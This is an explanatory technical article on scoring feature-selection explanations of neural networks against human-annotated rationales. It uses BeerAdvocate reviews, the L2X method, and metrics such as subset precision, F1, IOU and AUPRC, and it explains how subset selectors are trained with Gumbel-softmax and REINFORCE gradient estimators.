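# Subset precision: scoring feature-selection explanations against human-annotated rationales

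## What is a feature-selection explanation, and why compare it with human annotations?

A feature-selection explanation identifies a small part of the input, such as ten words of a product review, as the basis for one prediction of a machine-learning model. Subset precision scores these explanations by the share of selected words that lie inside text people have marked as relevant, averaged over many inputs. Researchers usually report it alongside a mean squared error, the average squared difference between the actual ratings and the ratings a network predicts from the selected words alone. Reporting both became standard on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers describe and rate beers.

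*Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (Paulus, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reproduces one of these reviews, which is 88 words long. The reviewer describes the beer's colour and foam, then its smell, then its taste and mouthfeel, and ends by calling it easy to drink, though not something for every night. The ratings are 3.5 for appearance, 4.0 for aroma, 4.5 for palate and 4.0 for taste. For aroma, the reviewer writes "Smells like Wheat and European hops, a little yeast in there too", and adds in the next sentence that there is some fruit, which is harder to detect.

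Suppose a model predicts 4.0 for aroma and someone wants to know why. A five-word explanation might consist of *smells*, *wheat*, *hops*, *yeast* and *fruit* (an invented example). The explanation is only this set of words and doesn't show how they combine.

Each word is a *feature*, meaning one part of the input that a researcher can keep or hide. Repeated words count separately, so *wheat*, which occurs in the review once under smell and once under taste, is two features. Hiding a word usually means replacing the numbers that represent it with zeros. The network that picks the subset is the *selector*, and the network that makes a prediction from the picked subset alone is the *predictor*. The selector must pick a fixed number of words, *k*; Paulus and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15. An 88-word review has about 39 million possible subsets at k = 5 and about 4.5 trillion at k = 10. These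 are too many to try, so the selector has to learn from many reviews which words to pick. It picks a new subset for each review, whereas ordinary feature selection in statistics yields one list of useful variables for a whole dataset.

### Two settings

Researchers use the word "explanation" for two different jobs here, and the beer experiments sit awkwardly between them.

In one, the model already exists. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) starts with a neural network that had learned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. It leaves the network unchanged and trains a selector, called L2X, to pick the ten words that carry the most information about the network's output. During training, a predictor helps by learning to reproduce that output from the picked words. The target is the network's output even when that output is wrong. In one of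 the paper's examples, the network classified a hostile review of a Bollywood film as positive, and the ten words have to account for that mistake.

Chen and colleagues reran the original network with everything except the ten words blanked out, and its prediction stayed the same for over 90% of the test reviews. They also showed the ten words to people, whose guesses about the sentiment matched the network's prediction 84.4% of the time. They did not use annotated rationales, the passages that people have marked as relevant to a label.

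The other job starts without a model and trains one that includes the selector. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector and a predictor together, which they call the "generator" and "encoder". The selector receives the whole review, and the predictor receives only the words selected. In their opening example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the selected phrase is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They call such a selection a rationale, and require it to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. They keep it short by penalizing each selected word rather than fixing k.

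This design is attractive because a word the predictor never received cannot have influenced it directly. Dai and Goebel (2026) go further in *Learn from A Rationalist*, writing that the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones the prediction uses. They contrast it with popular tools that explain a finished model from the outside and offer no such guarantee. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) are more cautious in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified with the same tests as any other method. Their caution seems right, if only because the selector still receives every word, and its choice is part of how the system arrives at a rating.

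Chen and colleagues designed the L2X task for explaining a model that had already been trained. Paulus and colleagues adopted the task for their beer-review experiments but trained their networks on the reviewers' own ratings. They explain in a footnote that using the original ratings let them use the existing annotations to compare methods. In *SIMPLE*, Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022) describe the same task as finding the words that best explain "the model's classification of a user's review". But they also train on the ratings, and their experiment has no earlier model whose classification the words could explain.

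This difference affects how to read the scores. L2X was originally meant to explain a finished model, but the only model in the beer experiments is the selector and predictor together, so its scores there don't measure how well it explains a finished model. Chen and colleagues' check of going back to the original network also has no exact counterpart. The closest is the squared error, which compares the predictor's output with the drinker's own rating.

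### Why explanations are hard to score

Scoring a prediction is easy because the drinker supplied the right answer, 4.0. The explanation is harder to score because nobody has a list of the words that a neural network really used. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, traces the difficulty to this gap. Making a true list would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the explanation.

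A person cannot tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. If an explanation of the aroma rating contained *tangerine*, which describes the colour in the review, the selector might have picked the wrong word, or the model might really depend on colour words when it predicts aroma. In the second case, the explanation would be correct and the model would be at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about heatmaps over images, where a person who finds an explanation odd cannot tell whether the explanation or the model has failed.

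Researchers can get closer to a true list of the features a model relies on by generating the data themselves. Chen and colleagues did this for L2X before they turned to movie reviews. In one of their datasets, each input is ten random numbers and the label depends on the first two, so a good explanation should pick those two. They still had to assume, from the network's low error rate, that it had learned to rely on those two numbers and ignore the rest. With real reviews, researchers don't even know which of a drinker's words the rating depends on, because nobody constructed that link.

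So researchers have people mark the relevant text in the reviews (for the beer reviews, the sentences that concern each aspect) and score the selector by how much its picks overlap with those marks. Once the annotations exist, researchers can test a new method without another human study, and two laboratories can compare scores on the same reviews. The drawback is that the annotations record a human judgment about the text, while the explanation is meant to describe a network.

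### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg describe this gap using the usual terms, *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They complain that many researchers conflate the two or never state which one they are evaluating.

An explanation can have either property without the other. As an example of plausibility alone, Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which an extra network, trained on human-written justifications, writes one for each prediction. These justifications are likely to sound sensible because the training examples did, but they are not guaranteed to match what the predicting network computed. Conversely, a beer model might learn from a quirk of its training data that drinkers who mention *lacing*, the foam left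 on the glass, tend to rate aroma generously. An explanation that picks *lacing* for the aroma rating would be faithful to this model, but most readers would call it wrong.

The confusion can do harm in real decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a person will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, since the judge has no reason to look further.

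Agreement with annotated rationales measures plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets with human rationales, state that such agreement does not establish whether the model relied on the marked words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still treats strong overlap as a good sign that a method has selected something sensible, and adds that similarity to human rationales may be desirable for some uses even when the explanation departs from the network's actual reasoning. That is reasonable for a tool meant to direct readers to the relevant sentence, but it does not help someone find out what the model depends on.

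### How human rationales became a score

People first collected rationales in order to teach models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators of movie reviews to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or to avoid it. From each highlighted review they made extra training examples by deleting one highlighted passage at a time. They then required the classifier to be less confident about the shortened review than about the original. For a positive review with word vector *x*, a shortened version *v* and classifier weights *w*, the requirement is

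w · x − w · v ≥ μ,

where μ is the size of the drop they wanted, with some allowance for exceptions. At the largest training size, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. For three of the four annotators in a timing study, marking rationales as well as the verdict took only about twice as long as giving the verdict alone. The highlighted passages were hints about why a *person* had reached a verdict, and Zaidan and colleagues used them as nothing more than that.

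Nine years later, Lei and colleagues contrasted their work with this earlier line by using human rationales only for testing. Their selector learns to find useful words from the ratings alone. They recognized that ambiguity about what counts as a rationale weakens this test in many tasks, so they looked for domains where the ambiguity is small. Beer reviews were suitable because it is fairly clear whether a sentence is about smell, for example, and an earlier research group had already labelled the sentences of about 1,000 reviews by aspect.

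Paulus and colleagues put the annotations to a third use. They studied gradient estimators, which are methods for training a network through a random, discrete choice, such as which k words to keep. They tested their estimators on three problems, each time checking whether the network had discovered the right hidden structure without being told it. For one problem, they generated moving points from hidden trees and measured how many of the trees' connections the network recovered. Another used arithmetic expressions, whose syntax determines the correct parse. The third used beer reviews, with the sentence annotations serving as the right answer. Paulus and colleagues used the annotations to define "ground truth subsets" and reported "subset precision" against these alongside the squared error. This is a weaker standard than in the first two problems, where the structure produced the data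 or determined the answer, because the annotations are labels that people attached to finished reviews.

In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues used the same format and the same three values of k to compare their estimator with earlier ones. By then, researchers were using the score mainly to rank training methods, and the quality of the explanations was secondary.

The older uses continue alongside this one. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) aligns a classifier's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word contributes inside the network) with human rationales, and also scores the result against such rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), also on hate speech, defines plausibility as alignment with human annotations and measures faithfulness separately. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied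 Explanations*, describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for plausibility. Sun notes that faithfulness also has to be measured by proxy, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

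## What do the annotations mark, and how is subset precision computed?

McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected the beer annotations while researching a different problem. In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, they wanted a program that could identify which aspect of the product each sentence of a review discusses. One of their sources was BeerAdvocate, from which they collected 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users. Each review has free text and ratings for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression. Later papers mostly call look "appearance", smell "aroma" and feel "palate". The program could learn from the ratings alone, but to check its output the researchers needed some reviews in which people had labelled every sentence.

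### Who labelled the sentences

McAuley and colleagues first tried Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers labelled 9,245 sentences from 1,000 reviews. The results were poor. The workers chose the same label as the researchers in only about 30% of cases, and guessing among five aspects would already give 20%. To allow for guessing, the paper uses Cohen's kappa,

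κ = (P − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where P is the share of sentences on which two labellers agree and K is the number of labels. Kappa is 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement. The Mechanical Turk labels reached 0.11.

The researchers then used the freelancing site oDesk to recruit two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews independently, which took about 40 hours. Their kappa was 0.93, which with five labels means they agreed on about 94% of sentences. They agreed about as well with McAuley, also a beer expert, who had labelled 100 reviews.

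So the labels are reliable, at least as answers to the question the labellers faced, which was what each sentence is about.

Later papers describe the same data slightly differently. Lei and colleagues count 994 annotated reviews and Paulus and colleagues count 993, but one review can change the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A discrepancy over the labels could matter more. McAuley and colleagues write that each sentence received either a single aspect or a mark for "ambiguous/irrelevant". Lei and colleagues write that a sentence can have several aspects, as does *EDUCE* (2019), a paper on a classifier that explains its predictions through learned concepts. If the sentence "smells and tastes of wheat" can have only one label, and that label is taste, a selector for aroma gets no credit for picking *smells*.

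### The labels mark topics, not reasons

McAuley and colleagues print a six-sentence review of a dark ale that covers look, smell, feel, taste, taste again and overall impression. The smell sentence begins "Excellent aroma" and then lists dark fruit, plum, raisin, red grape, vanilla, oak, caramel and toffee. The reviewer rated the smell 4.5. *Excellent* is probably a better clue to that rating than *oak*, but both words have the same label because both are in the smell sentence.

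Nobody asked the labellers which words explained a score, and they didn't mark individual words. Ahmed and colleagues, in their paper on the SIMPLE estimator, are therefore mistaken when they describe the annotations as marking "the words that best describe the review score" for each aspect. *EDUCE* calls these labels "gold rationales", which can give the same wrong impression.

Other researchers have collected annotations much closer to what Ahmed and colleagues describe. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, worked with restaurant and laptop reviews in which annotators had marked only the words that express an opinion. They illustrate the difference with a sentence from the beer data in which a reviewer mentions trying several beers of a certain style and adds, "haven't really been taken by any of them". The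 beer annotations cover all 18 words of the sentence, whereas the other scheme would cover only the eight quoted words.

The wheat-beer review from the previous section is a harder case. Its main aroma sentence mentions wheat, hops and a little yeast, without clear praise or complaint. An annotator could easily label the sentence as being about smell, but would find little in it that justifies a 4.0.

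An ordinary word such as *smells*, which names the topic but expresses no opinion, is a hit under the beer labels but would be a miss under the opinion labels. Wagner and Foster found that automatic explanations of their classifier often included such topic words (*food*, *service*, *laptop*). They thought this reasonable because the classifier may need these words to find the opinion about the relevant aspect.

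McAuley and colleagues were aware of the distinction. Their program keeps one set of weights for words that show what a sentence is about, such as *body* for feel, and another for words that show whether the writer liked it. As a separate task, they had the program pick the sentence that best explains each rating. But they scored that task against the same topic labels, so they were already treating topic as a stand-in for explanation when they introduced the labels.

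In many reviews, headers make the topic easy to find. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that drinkers often write "a:" or "appearance:" before the part on looks and "smell:" or "nose:" before the part on aroma. The text between one header and the next very likely concerns the aspect the first one names, so the paper uses this pattern to extract passages about appearance automatically and build a dataset from them. A selector could use the same pattern. Picking "smell:" and the nine words after it would usually score close to 100%, although the header doesn't indicate whether the beer smelled good. Training still pushes the selector toward words that reveal the rating, because the predictor needs some of them, but the precision score doesn't measure whether the selector picks them.

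Topic labels are adequate for some purposes. *EDUCE* trained one model to predict all five ratings, then computed precision separately for each learned concept to find out what it was about. One concept had a precision of 97% on appearance, which is good evidence that it detected text about appearance, but weaker evidence that the selected words explain an appearance rating.

### Why researchers train on decorrelated reviews

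Drinkers who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too. Lei and colleagues report that the correlation between pairs of the five ratings averages 63.5% (0.635 on the usual scale) and reaches 79.1% for taste and overall impression.

Scoring an aroma selector against aroma sentences can penalize it for picking useful words. If a drinker calls the taste delicious, the aroma rating is probably high too, so *delicious* helps to predict it. Picking the word still counts as a miss because it isn't in an aroma sentence.

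McAuley and colleagues had already trained simple predictors on whole reviews and found that *skunky* was among the strongest signs of a one-star rating for every aspect, although it plainly refers to smell. When they predicted each rating only from the sentences about that aspect, the predictions were unexpectedly 32% worse, even with accurate sentence labels, because the predictor could no longer use the correlation between aspect ratings. Sentence labels helped only after they added a component that models this correlation. A network trained only to predict the aroma rating can therefore improve its predictions by using text outside the aroma sentences.

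Lei and colleagues dealt with this by choosing their training reviews. For each aspect, they

1. fitted a linear regression that predicts the aspect's rating from the reviewer's other four ratings;
2. picked the reviews for which this prediction was furthest off;
3. kept adding reviews in that order until the correlation among those chosen began to rise sharply.

The procedure favours reviews such as one that rates a beer 2 for aroma and 4.5 for everything else (an invented example). The other ratings and praise of the taste don't help predict the aroma rating, so a network has to find the text about smell. This left about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, or 5% to 6% of the full collection. The stopping point was a matter of judgment, since the paper gives no numerical threshold for a sharp rise.

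Even in the chosen subset, the taste rating had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall rating, so Lei and colleagues left taste out of their evaluation. Ahmed and colleagues later included it, as did Paulus and colleagues, who note that precision on taste tends to be lower for all methods and attribute this to the remaining correlation.

Decorrelation makes the annotations a fairer standard by changing what the model learns. A network trained on ordinary reviews might well depend on taste words to predict aroma, and an explanation that correctly reported this would get a low score. Training on decorrelated reviews makes this dependence less likely. A high precision is therefore partly a result of how Lei and colleagues chose the training data, and the same method might score lower if trained on the full collection.

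The published tables report squared error and precision on different reviews. Paulus and colleagues compute squared error on 5,000 held-out reviews from the decorrelated subset for each aspect. They compute precision on the 993 annotated reviews, which are the same for all four aspects and which the experts labelled years before anyone decorrelated the data.

### The formula

For review *i*, let Sᵢ be the set of *k* word positions that the selector picks, and let Rᵢ be the set of positions inside sentences labelled with the aspect. The precision for that review is the number of positions in both sets, divided by *k*. Subset precision is the average over all N annotated reviews:

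subset precision = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / k.

Because *k* is the same for every review, this equals the total number of hits divided by the total number of picks. The two can differ when the selector determines how many words to pick, as in the experiments of Lei and colleagues. They report the share of text selected beside each precision, 13–14% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The average review has 145 words, so 7% is about ten words, roughly the same length as a selection with *k* = 10.

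Some details of the counting affect the result. Paulus and colleagues truncate reviews longer than 350 words and pad shorter ones with empty positions, because their networks need inputs of equal length. The 88-word wheat-beer review has 262 empty positions. At evaluation the selector marks exactly *k* different positions, so each position counts at most once. If the aroma sentence mentions *hops* twice, though, both mentions can count as hits.

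The paper does not say how it scores a pick that lands on an empty position. If a selector picks ten positions, of which six are hits and two are empty, its precision is 60% if the empty picks count as misses and 75% if they are excluded. A well-trained selector should rarely pick empty positions, but comparing precision across papers assumes that they all treat these picks the same way.

There is a similar gap for reviews that never mention the aspect, where Rᵢ is empty and every possible selection scores 0. Paulus and colleagues use the same 993 reviews for all aspects and describe no exception for them. Any such reviews would lower every method's score by the same proportion, so a method with a higher score would lose more points.

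### A worked example

Suppose a 145-word review contains one 22-word sentence about aroma. A selector with k = 10 picks six words inside that sentence and four elsewhere. These numbers are invented but typical in size.

Its precision is 6/10, or 60%. How good that is depends on the *base rate*, the average precision of random picking. The base rate equals the annotated share of the text, 22/145 or 15%, so the selector does about four times as well as chance. Random picking would find six or more of the 22 annotated words in only about one review in 1,100.

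The selector has found 6 of the 22 annotated words, which gives a *recall* of 27%. Researchers often combine precision and recall in their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2 · |S ∩ R| / (|S| + |R|) = 12/32 ≈ 0.38.

The same selection therefore has a precision of 60% but an F1 of 0.38. F1 is low mainly because ten picks cannot cover 22 words. Even if all ten were hits, recall would be 45% and F1 about 0.63.

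The base rate differs between reviews and between aspects because reviewers write more about some things than others. In the wheat-beer review, the two sentences about smell total 30 words, so picking words at random would give 34% precision if both sentences have the aroma label, and 14% if only the one that starts with *smells* has it. Neither Paulus and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues report a base rate beside their precision scores, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference between two aspects is due to the selectors.

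Results from the ERASER benchmark show that a score can be misleading without this comparison. DeYoung and colleagues gave random importance scores to words in each of their seven datasets and measured agreement with human rationales on a scale from 0 to 1. The random scores reached 0.594 on CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions in which annotators had marked much of the text, but only 0.014 on Evidence Inference, where the inputs are complete articles on medical trials. LIME, a popular tool for explaining trained models, scored 0.544 on CoS-E, which is worse than random. Attention weights scored 0.506 on Evidence Inference, about 36 times the random result.

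### Ceilings and filler words

Precision also has an upper limit that depends on the length of the annotated text. A selector that must pick *k* words cannot score more than

min(|R|, k) / k.

The wheat-beer review has one sentence about how the beer feels in the mouth: "Almost feels like drinking Champagne, medium mouthful otherwise". With k = 10, a selector that picks all eight of its words must still pick two others, so its precision cannot exceed 80%. The maximum is 53% with k = 15 and 100% with k = 5.

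Some decline in precision from *k* = 5 to *k* = 15 is to be expected even if the selector makes no mistakes. The 1,000 reviews that the experts labelled have about nine sentences each, so if the reviews are of average length, a typical sentence has about 16 words. When a review has only one typical sentence on the aspect, that sentence has barely enough words for a perfect selector at *k* = 15. If the sentence has fewer than 15 words, the selector has to choose some words outside it, which lowers its precision.

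All words in the sentence count equally. In "Smells like Wheat and European hops, a little yeast in there too", the words *like*, *and*, *a*, *in*, *there* and *too* count as much as *hops*. With k = 5, a selector could pick *and*, *a*, *in*, *there* and *too*, none of which describe the beer, and score 100%. Another could pick *wheat*, *hops* and *yeast* from this sentence plus *wheat* and *fruit* from the taste sentence, and score only 60%, even though its five words give a reader a much better idea of the aroma.

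Punctuation may also count, because the reviews that Lei and colleagues print separate commas and full stops as if they were words. If the selector can pick them, the sentence about Champagne has ten positions instead of eight, and the selector could score 100% at k = 10 by adding the comma and the full stop to the eight words.

Wagner and Foster avoid some of this by leaving function words (such as *the*, *of* and *and*) out of their comparison, because the automatic explanations concentrated on content words while the human annotations included whole phrases. The same rule would remove the credit for *in there too* in the beer data. It would also shorten the annotated sentences, which would lower the ceilings unless the selector could pick fewer words.

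Sentence labels also reward selectors that pick neighbouring words. Once such a selector has found *smells*, the words that follow it are probably hits too, whatever they are. Picking a run of words at random brings no advantage on average, since the run will usually land in the wrong sentence. But a selector that has found the right sentence can fill its quota there, while one that looks for the most informative words across the whole review risks a miss with every pick. The advantage may be deserved, because a phrase is easier to understand than ten scattered words, but it comes from finding the right sentence, not the reason for the rating.

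### Other measures of agreement

DeYoung and colleagues defined several measures for ERASER because some methods in the benchmark pick words and others score every word. They decided that requiring an exact match between the model's rationale and the human one was too strict, since one extra word breaks the match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

For methods that pick words, they use *token-level F1*, which is the F1 of the worked example, and a measure based on *intersection over union*, or IOU. The latter compares whole passages. The IOU of two passages is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either:

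IOU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A passage the model picked counts as a match if its IOU with at least one human passage is above 0.5. The final score is an F1 computed from these matches, so a passage counts either fully or not at all.

These measures can rank the same selections in different orders. The table applies them to three invented selections, all with k = 10.

| Selection | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IOU match |
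|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-word sentence; ten scattered picks, six inside | 60% | 27% | 0.38 | no |
| 22-word sentence; ten consecutive picks, all inside | 100% | 45% | 0.63 | no (0.45) |
| 8-word sentence; ten consecutive picks that cover it | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | yes (0.80) |

The selector scored highest on precision when it picked ten words from the middle of a long sentence, but highest on the other measures when it covered the short sentence and two words beyond it. With *k* = 10, a selector cannot get an IOU match for any single sentence of 20 words or more. IOU favors rationales about as long as the human one, and a selector with a fixed *k* cannot adjust its length to match.

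Recall and F1 also assume that the annotators marked everything relevant. DeYoung and colleagues warn that many rationales in their benchmark are sufficient to support the answer but leave out other evidence, so they collected fuller annotations for some datasets. The beer data do not have this problem in the same form, because the experts labelled every sentence. Recall there would measure how much of the text about aroma the selector covered. Few people would want a ten-word explanation to cover all of it, which is a fair argument for reporting precision instead.

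For methods that score every word, ERASER uses the area under the precision–recall curve (*AUPRC*). It first selects only the highest-scoring word, then lowers the threshold to select more, recording precision and recall at each step. The area under the curve summarizes all thresholds in one number. Suppose a text has five words, of which annotators marked two, and the method ranks the marked words first and third. When the first marked word is selected, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. When the second is selected, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Averaging the two precisions gives an AUPRC of about 0.83.

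AUPRC doesn't use *k*, so a perfect ranking can score 1 even on short sentences. A random ranking scores roughly the annotated share of the text, which is why the random scores on CoS-E and Evidence Inference were so far apart. Researchers could also compute AUPRC for the beer selectors, since the networks of Paulus and colleagues score each position before picking the subset. It would then measure the selector's ranking of all the words rather than the ten words that the predictor receives.

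### How much does a fixed length cost?

Wagner and Foster directly estimate how much a fixed length can lower agreement. They trained twelve copies of a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, with different random seeds. Each copy received a sentence from a restaurant or laptop review and an aspect, such as food quality, and classified the opinion of that aspect as positive, negative or neutral. Wagner and Foster then ranked the words of each sentence by importance, using a gradient method and LIME. The gradient method calculates how strongly a small change to each word's numerical representation would affect the model's error. LIME hides words in many random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

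Each explanation was a fixed share of the sentence, chosen using the ranking, and was scored against the marked opinion words with F1. Agreement was poor. Selecting every word gives an F1 of 60.6 (out of 100), and both methods beat that only narrowly and not in every run. Both did best when the explanation took up about half the sentence or more.

The human annotations varied more in length. Most covered less than 30% of the sentence, but about a quarter covered half of it or more, and 3.4% were empty because the sentence expressed no opinion. So Wagner and Foster kept the word rankings but chose the length that gave the best agreement for each sentence. Average F1 rose to 81.1 for the gradient method and 84.2 for LIME. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from picking the wrong number of words rather than from ranking them badly.

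These figures are an upper bound, since the researchers used the human answer to choose each length. The length they chose could differ from that of the human annotation. If a method ranks an irrelevant word first, for example, the best choice may be to take one more word. Choosing lengths this way would improve the score of any ranking, even a random one, so the rise of more than 20 points overstates what a selector could achieve by learning to choose its own length.

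Beer selectors with a fixed *k* face the same mismatch, but subset precision penalizes it only when the annotated text is shorter than *k*, because the surplus picks count as misses. When the annotated text is longer, leaving out annotated words doesn't lower the score, so a small *k* makes a high score easier to reach.

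## How are subset selectors trained, and what does their squared error measure?

A selector trained on beer reviews learns which words to pick by using the predictor's errors in guessing the ratings. The same training produces the squared error that researchers report alongside subset precision.

### From a review to an error

Paulus and colleagues train separate networks for each aspect. One training step on one review goes as follows:

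1. Each word becomes a list of 200 numbers, its *embedding*, which Lei and colleagues had prepared in advance.
2. The selector gives every word a score.
3. A random draw that favours high scores picks *k* words.
4. The embeddings of all other words become zeros.
5. The predictor reads the result and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its guess at the rating.
6. The loss is the squared gap between this guess and the drinker's rating, rescaled to the same range. Both networks then change slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

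If the drinker gave 4.0 out of 5 for aroma, the target is 0.8. A guess of 0.7 has a loss of 0.01.

The picked words keep their places in the review, and zeros replace the other words. The predictor's first layer processes three neighbouring positions at a time, so it can distinguish *not great* from *great* only if the selector picks both words.

Paulus and colleagues built two selectors. The simple one scores each word from its embedding alone, so in the wheat-beer review it must give *wheat* the same score in the smell sentence as in the taste sentence, although only the first is a hit for aroma. The complex one has two more layers, which let each score depend on the two words on either side, so it can learn to score *wheat* higher shortly after *smells*.

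For each method, they tried 25 random combinations of settings and kept the model with the lowest squared error on held-out reviews, regardless of its precision.

### What L2X maximizes

This design comes from L2X, which Chen and colleagues derived from a measure called *mutual information*. Let Y be the output of the model they want to explain and X_S the words the selector picks. The mutual information of the two is

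I(X_S; Y) = E[ log ( P(X_S, Y) / (P(X_S) · P(Y)) ) ],

where E denotes an average over reviews. It is zero if the picked words reveal nothing about the output, and grows as they reveal more. L2X looks for the selector that makes it as large as possible with *k* words per review. Since the selector has no influence on how the outputs vary overall, this amounts to maximizing

E[ log P(Y | X_S) ],

the average log-probability of the model's output given the picked words. Chen and colleagues also describe the goal in terms of messages. The best selector picks the words after which someone would need the shortest message, on average, to learn the model's output.

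Nobody can calculate P(Y | X_S) for a real network, because that would mean averaging its output over every review that could contain those words. L2X therefore trains a predictor, Q, to approximate it. Whatever Q is,

E[ log P(Y | X_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ],

and the two sides are equal only if Q is exactly right. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*, a quantity that researchers can compute and that never exceeds the one they care about. Training raises it by improving both networks together. One predictor can serve every possible subset because the zeros keep its input the same size.

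For a classifier, each review contributes the sum over labels of P(label | full review) × log Q(label | picked words). Suppose the classifier assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive. The sum is −0.33 if the predictor also assigns 90%, −0.36 if it assigns 80%, and −0.47 if it assigns 99%. So the predictor does best by matching the classifier's probabilities, even where the true label is positive and 99% would be closer to the truth.

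A low value of the bound can mean either that the selector picked uninformative words or that the predictor did not learn to use informative ones.

### How L2X draws the words

The selector's scores give each word *i* a probability pᵢ. A well-known method for drawing one word with these probabilities is the *Gumbel-max trick*. It adds random noise to each log-probability, Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) with uᵢ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and takes the word with the largest total. L2X replaces "take the largest" with a smooth formula, the Gumbel-softmax:

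Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

The values sum to 1, and the *temperature* τ controls how evenly they spread. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1, which usually leaves nearly all the weight on one word. To select *k* words, L2X draws *k* of these vectors independently and keeps each word's largest value,

Vᵢ = max(Cᵢ¹, …, Cᵢᵏ).

L2X then multiplies each word's embedding by Vᵢ, which shrinks most of the embeddings to almost zero. After training, it stops adding noise and picks the *k* words with the highest scores.

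Independent draws can land on the same word. If one word has half the probability, ten draws hit it five times on average, leaving about five draws for other words. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) illustrates the problem with a six-word movie review, "read the book forget the movie". L2X was allowed ten words, enough to keep the whole review, but it left some out, and the sentiment classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

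### The original tests

When Chen and colleagues reran their movie-review classifier on only the ten selected words, it made the same prediction as on the full review for 90.8% of the test reviews. They call this figure *post-hoc accuracy*. They used 50,000 IMDB reviews, which averaged 231 words, and set aside half of them for testing. Xie and Ermon repeated the experiment and got 90.7% for L2X and 91.7% for their own method, which never draws the same word twice.

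The 84.4% agreement with human readers comes from workers on Mechanical Turk, who judged 500 reviews from ten words each. Chen and colleagues compare this with 83.3% for people who read the full reviews, a figure from another paper. Workers judged some reviews neutral, and Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether these lowered the score or were excluded from it.

The 90.8% is good evidence that the ten words are enough to reproduce the classifier's decision. It would be easier to judge if the paper also gave the result for ten random words, because with two labels, even a classifier that ignored its input would often repeat its earlier answer.

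### Why picking words blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn from *gradients*, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The software then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work when the selector makes a hard choice of words. Suppose *k* = 1, *wheat* has a score of 2.0 and *tangerine* has 1.9. If *tangerine* rises to 1.95, the selector still picks *wheat* and the predictor makes the same guess, so the gradient is zero. Just above 2.0, the selector switches to *tangerine* and the loss jumps.

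Paulus and colleagues point out that choosing a subset has a derivative almost everywhere, contrary to the usual explanation, and that the problem is the jumps. When random noise is added to the scores, raising the score for *tangerine* makes the selector pick it more often, so the *average* loss changes smoothly and has a useful gradient. But each single draw has a gradient of zero, so averaging the gradients of many draws also gives zero. If the function had no jumps, the average of the gradients would equal the gradient of the average.

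Computing the average loss exactly would mean running the predictor on every possible subset, so researchers estimate its gradient from a few randomly drawn subsets. An estimate can have *bias*, meaning it is wrong on average, or *variance*, meaning it varies widely from one draw to the next.

### Learning from the loss alone

The classical solution, the *score-function estimator* or REINFORCE, doesn't need a derivative of the pick. It draws a subset S, measures the loss L(S) and uses

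L(S) · ∇ log p(S)

as its estimate, where p(S) is the probability of drawing that subset and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the scores. Subsets with a high loss become less likely. The estimate is right on average but varies a lot.

A made-up example shows both properties. The selector picks one of two words, A and B, each with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.04 with A and 0.02 with B. The true gradient with respect to A's score is 0.005, so training should lower that score. A draw of A gives an estimate of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and a draw of B gives 0.02 × (−0.5) = −0.01. These estimates average to the true gradient, but half the draws have the wrong sign.

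Subtracting the average loss, 0.03, before multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for A and (−0.01) × (−0.5) = 0.005 for B, so every draw is exactly right. This technique is called a *control variate*. In real problems it doesn't make every draw exact, and researchers estimate the average loss from several draws on the same review.

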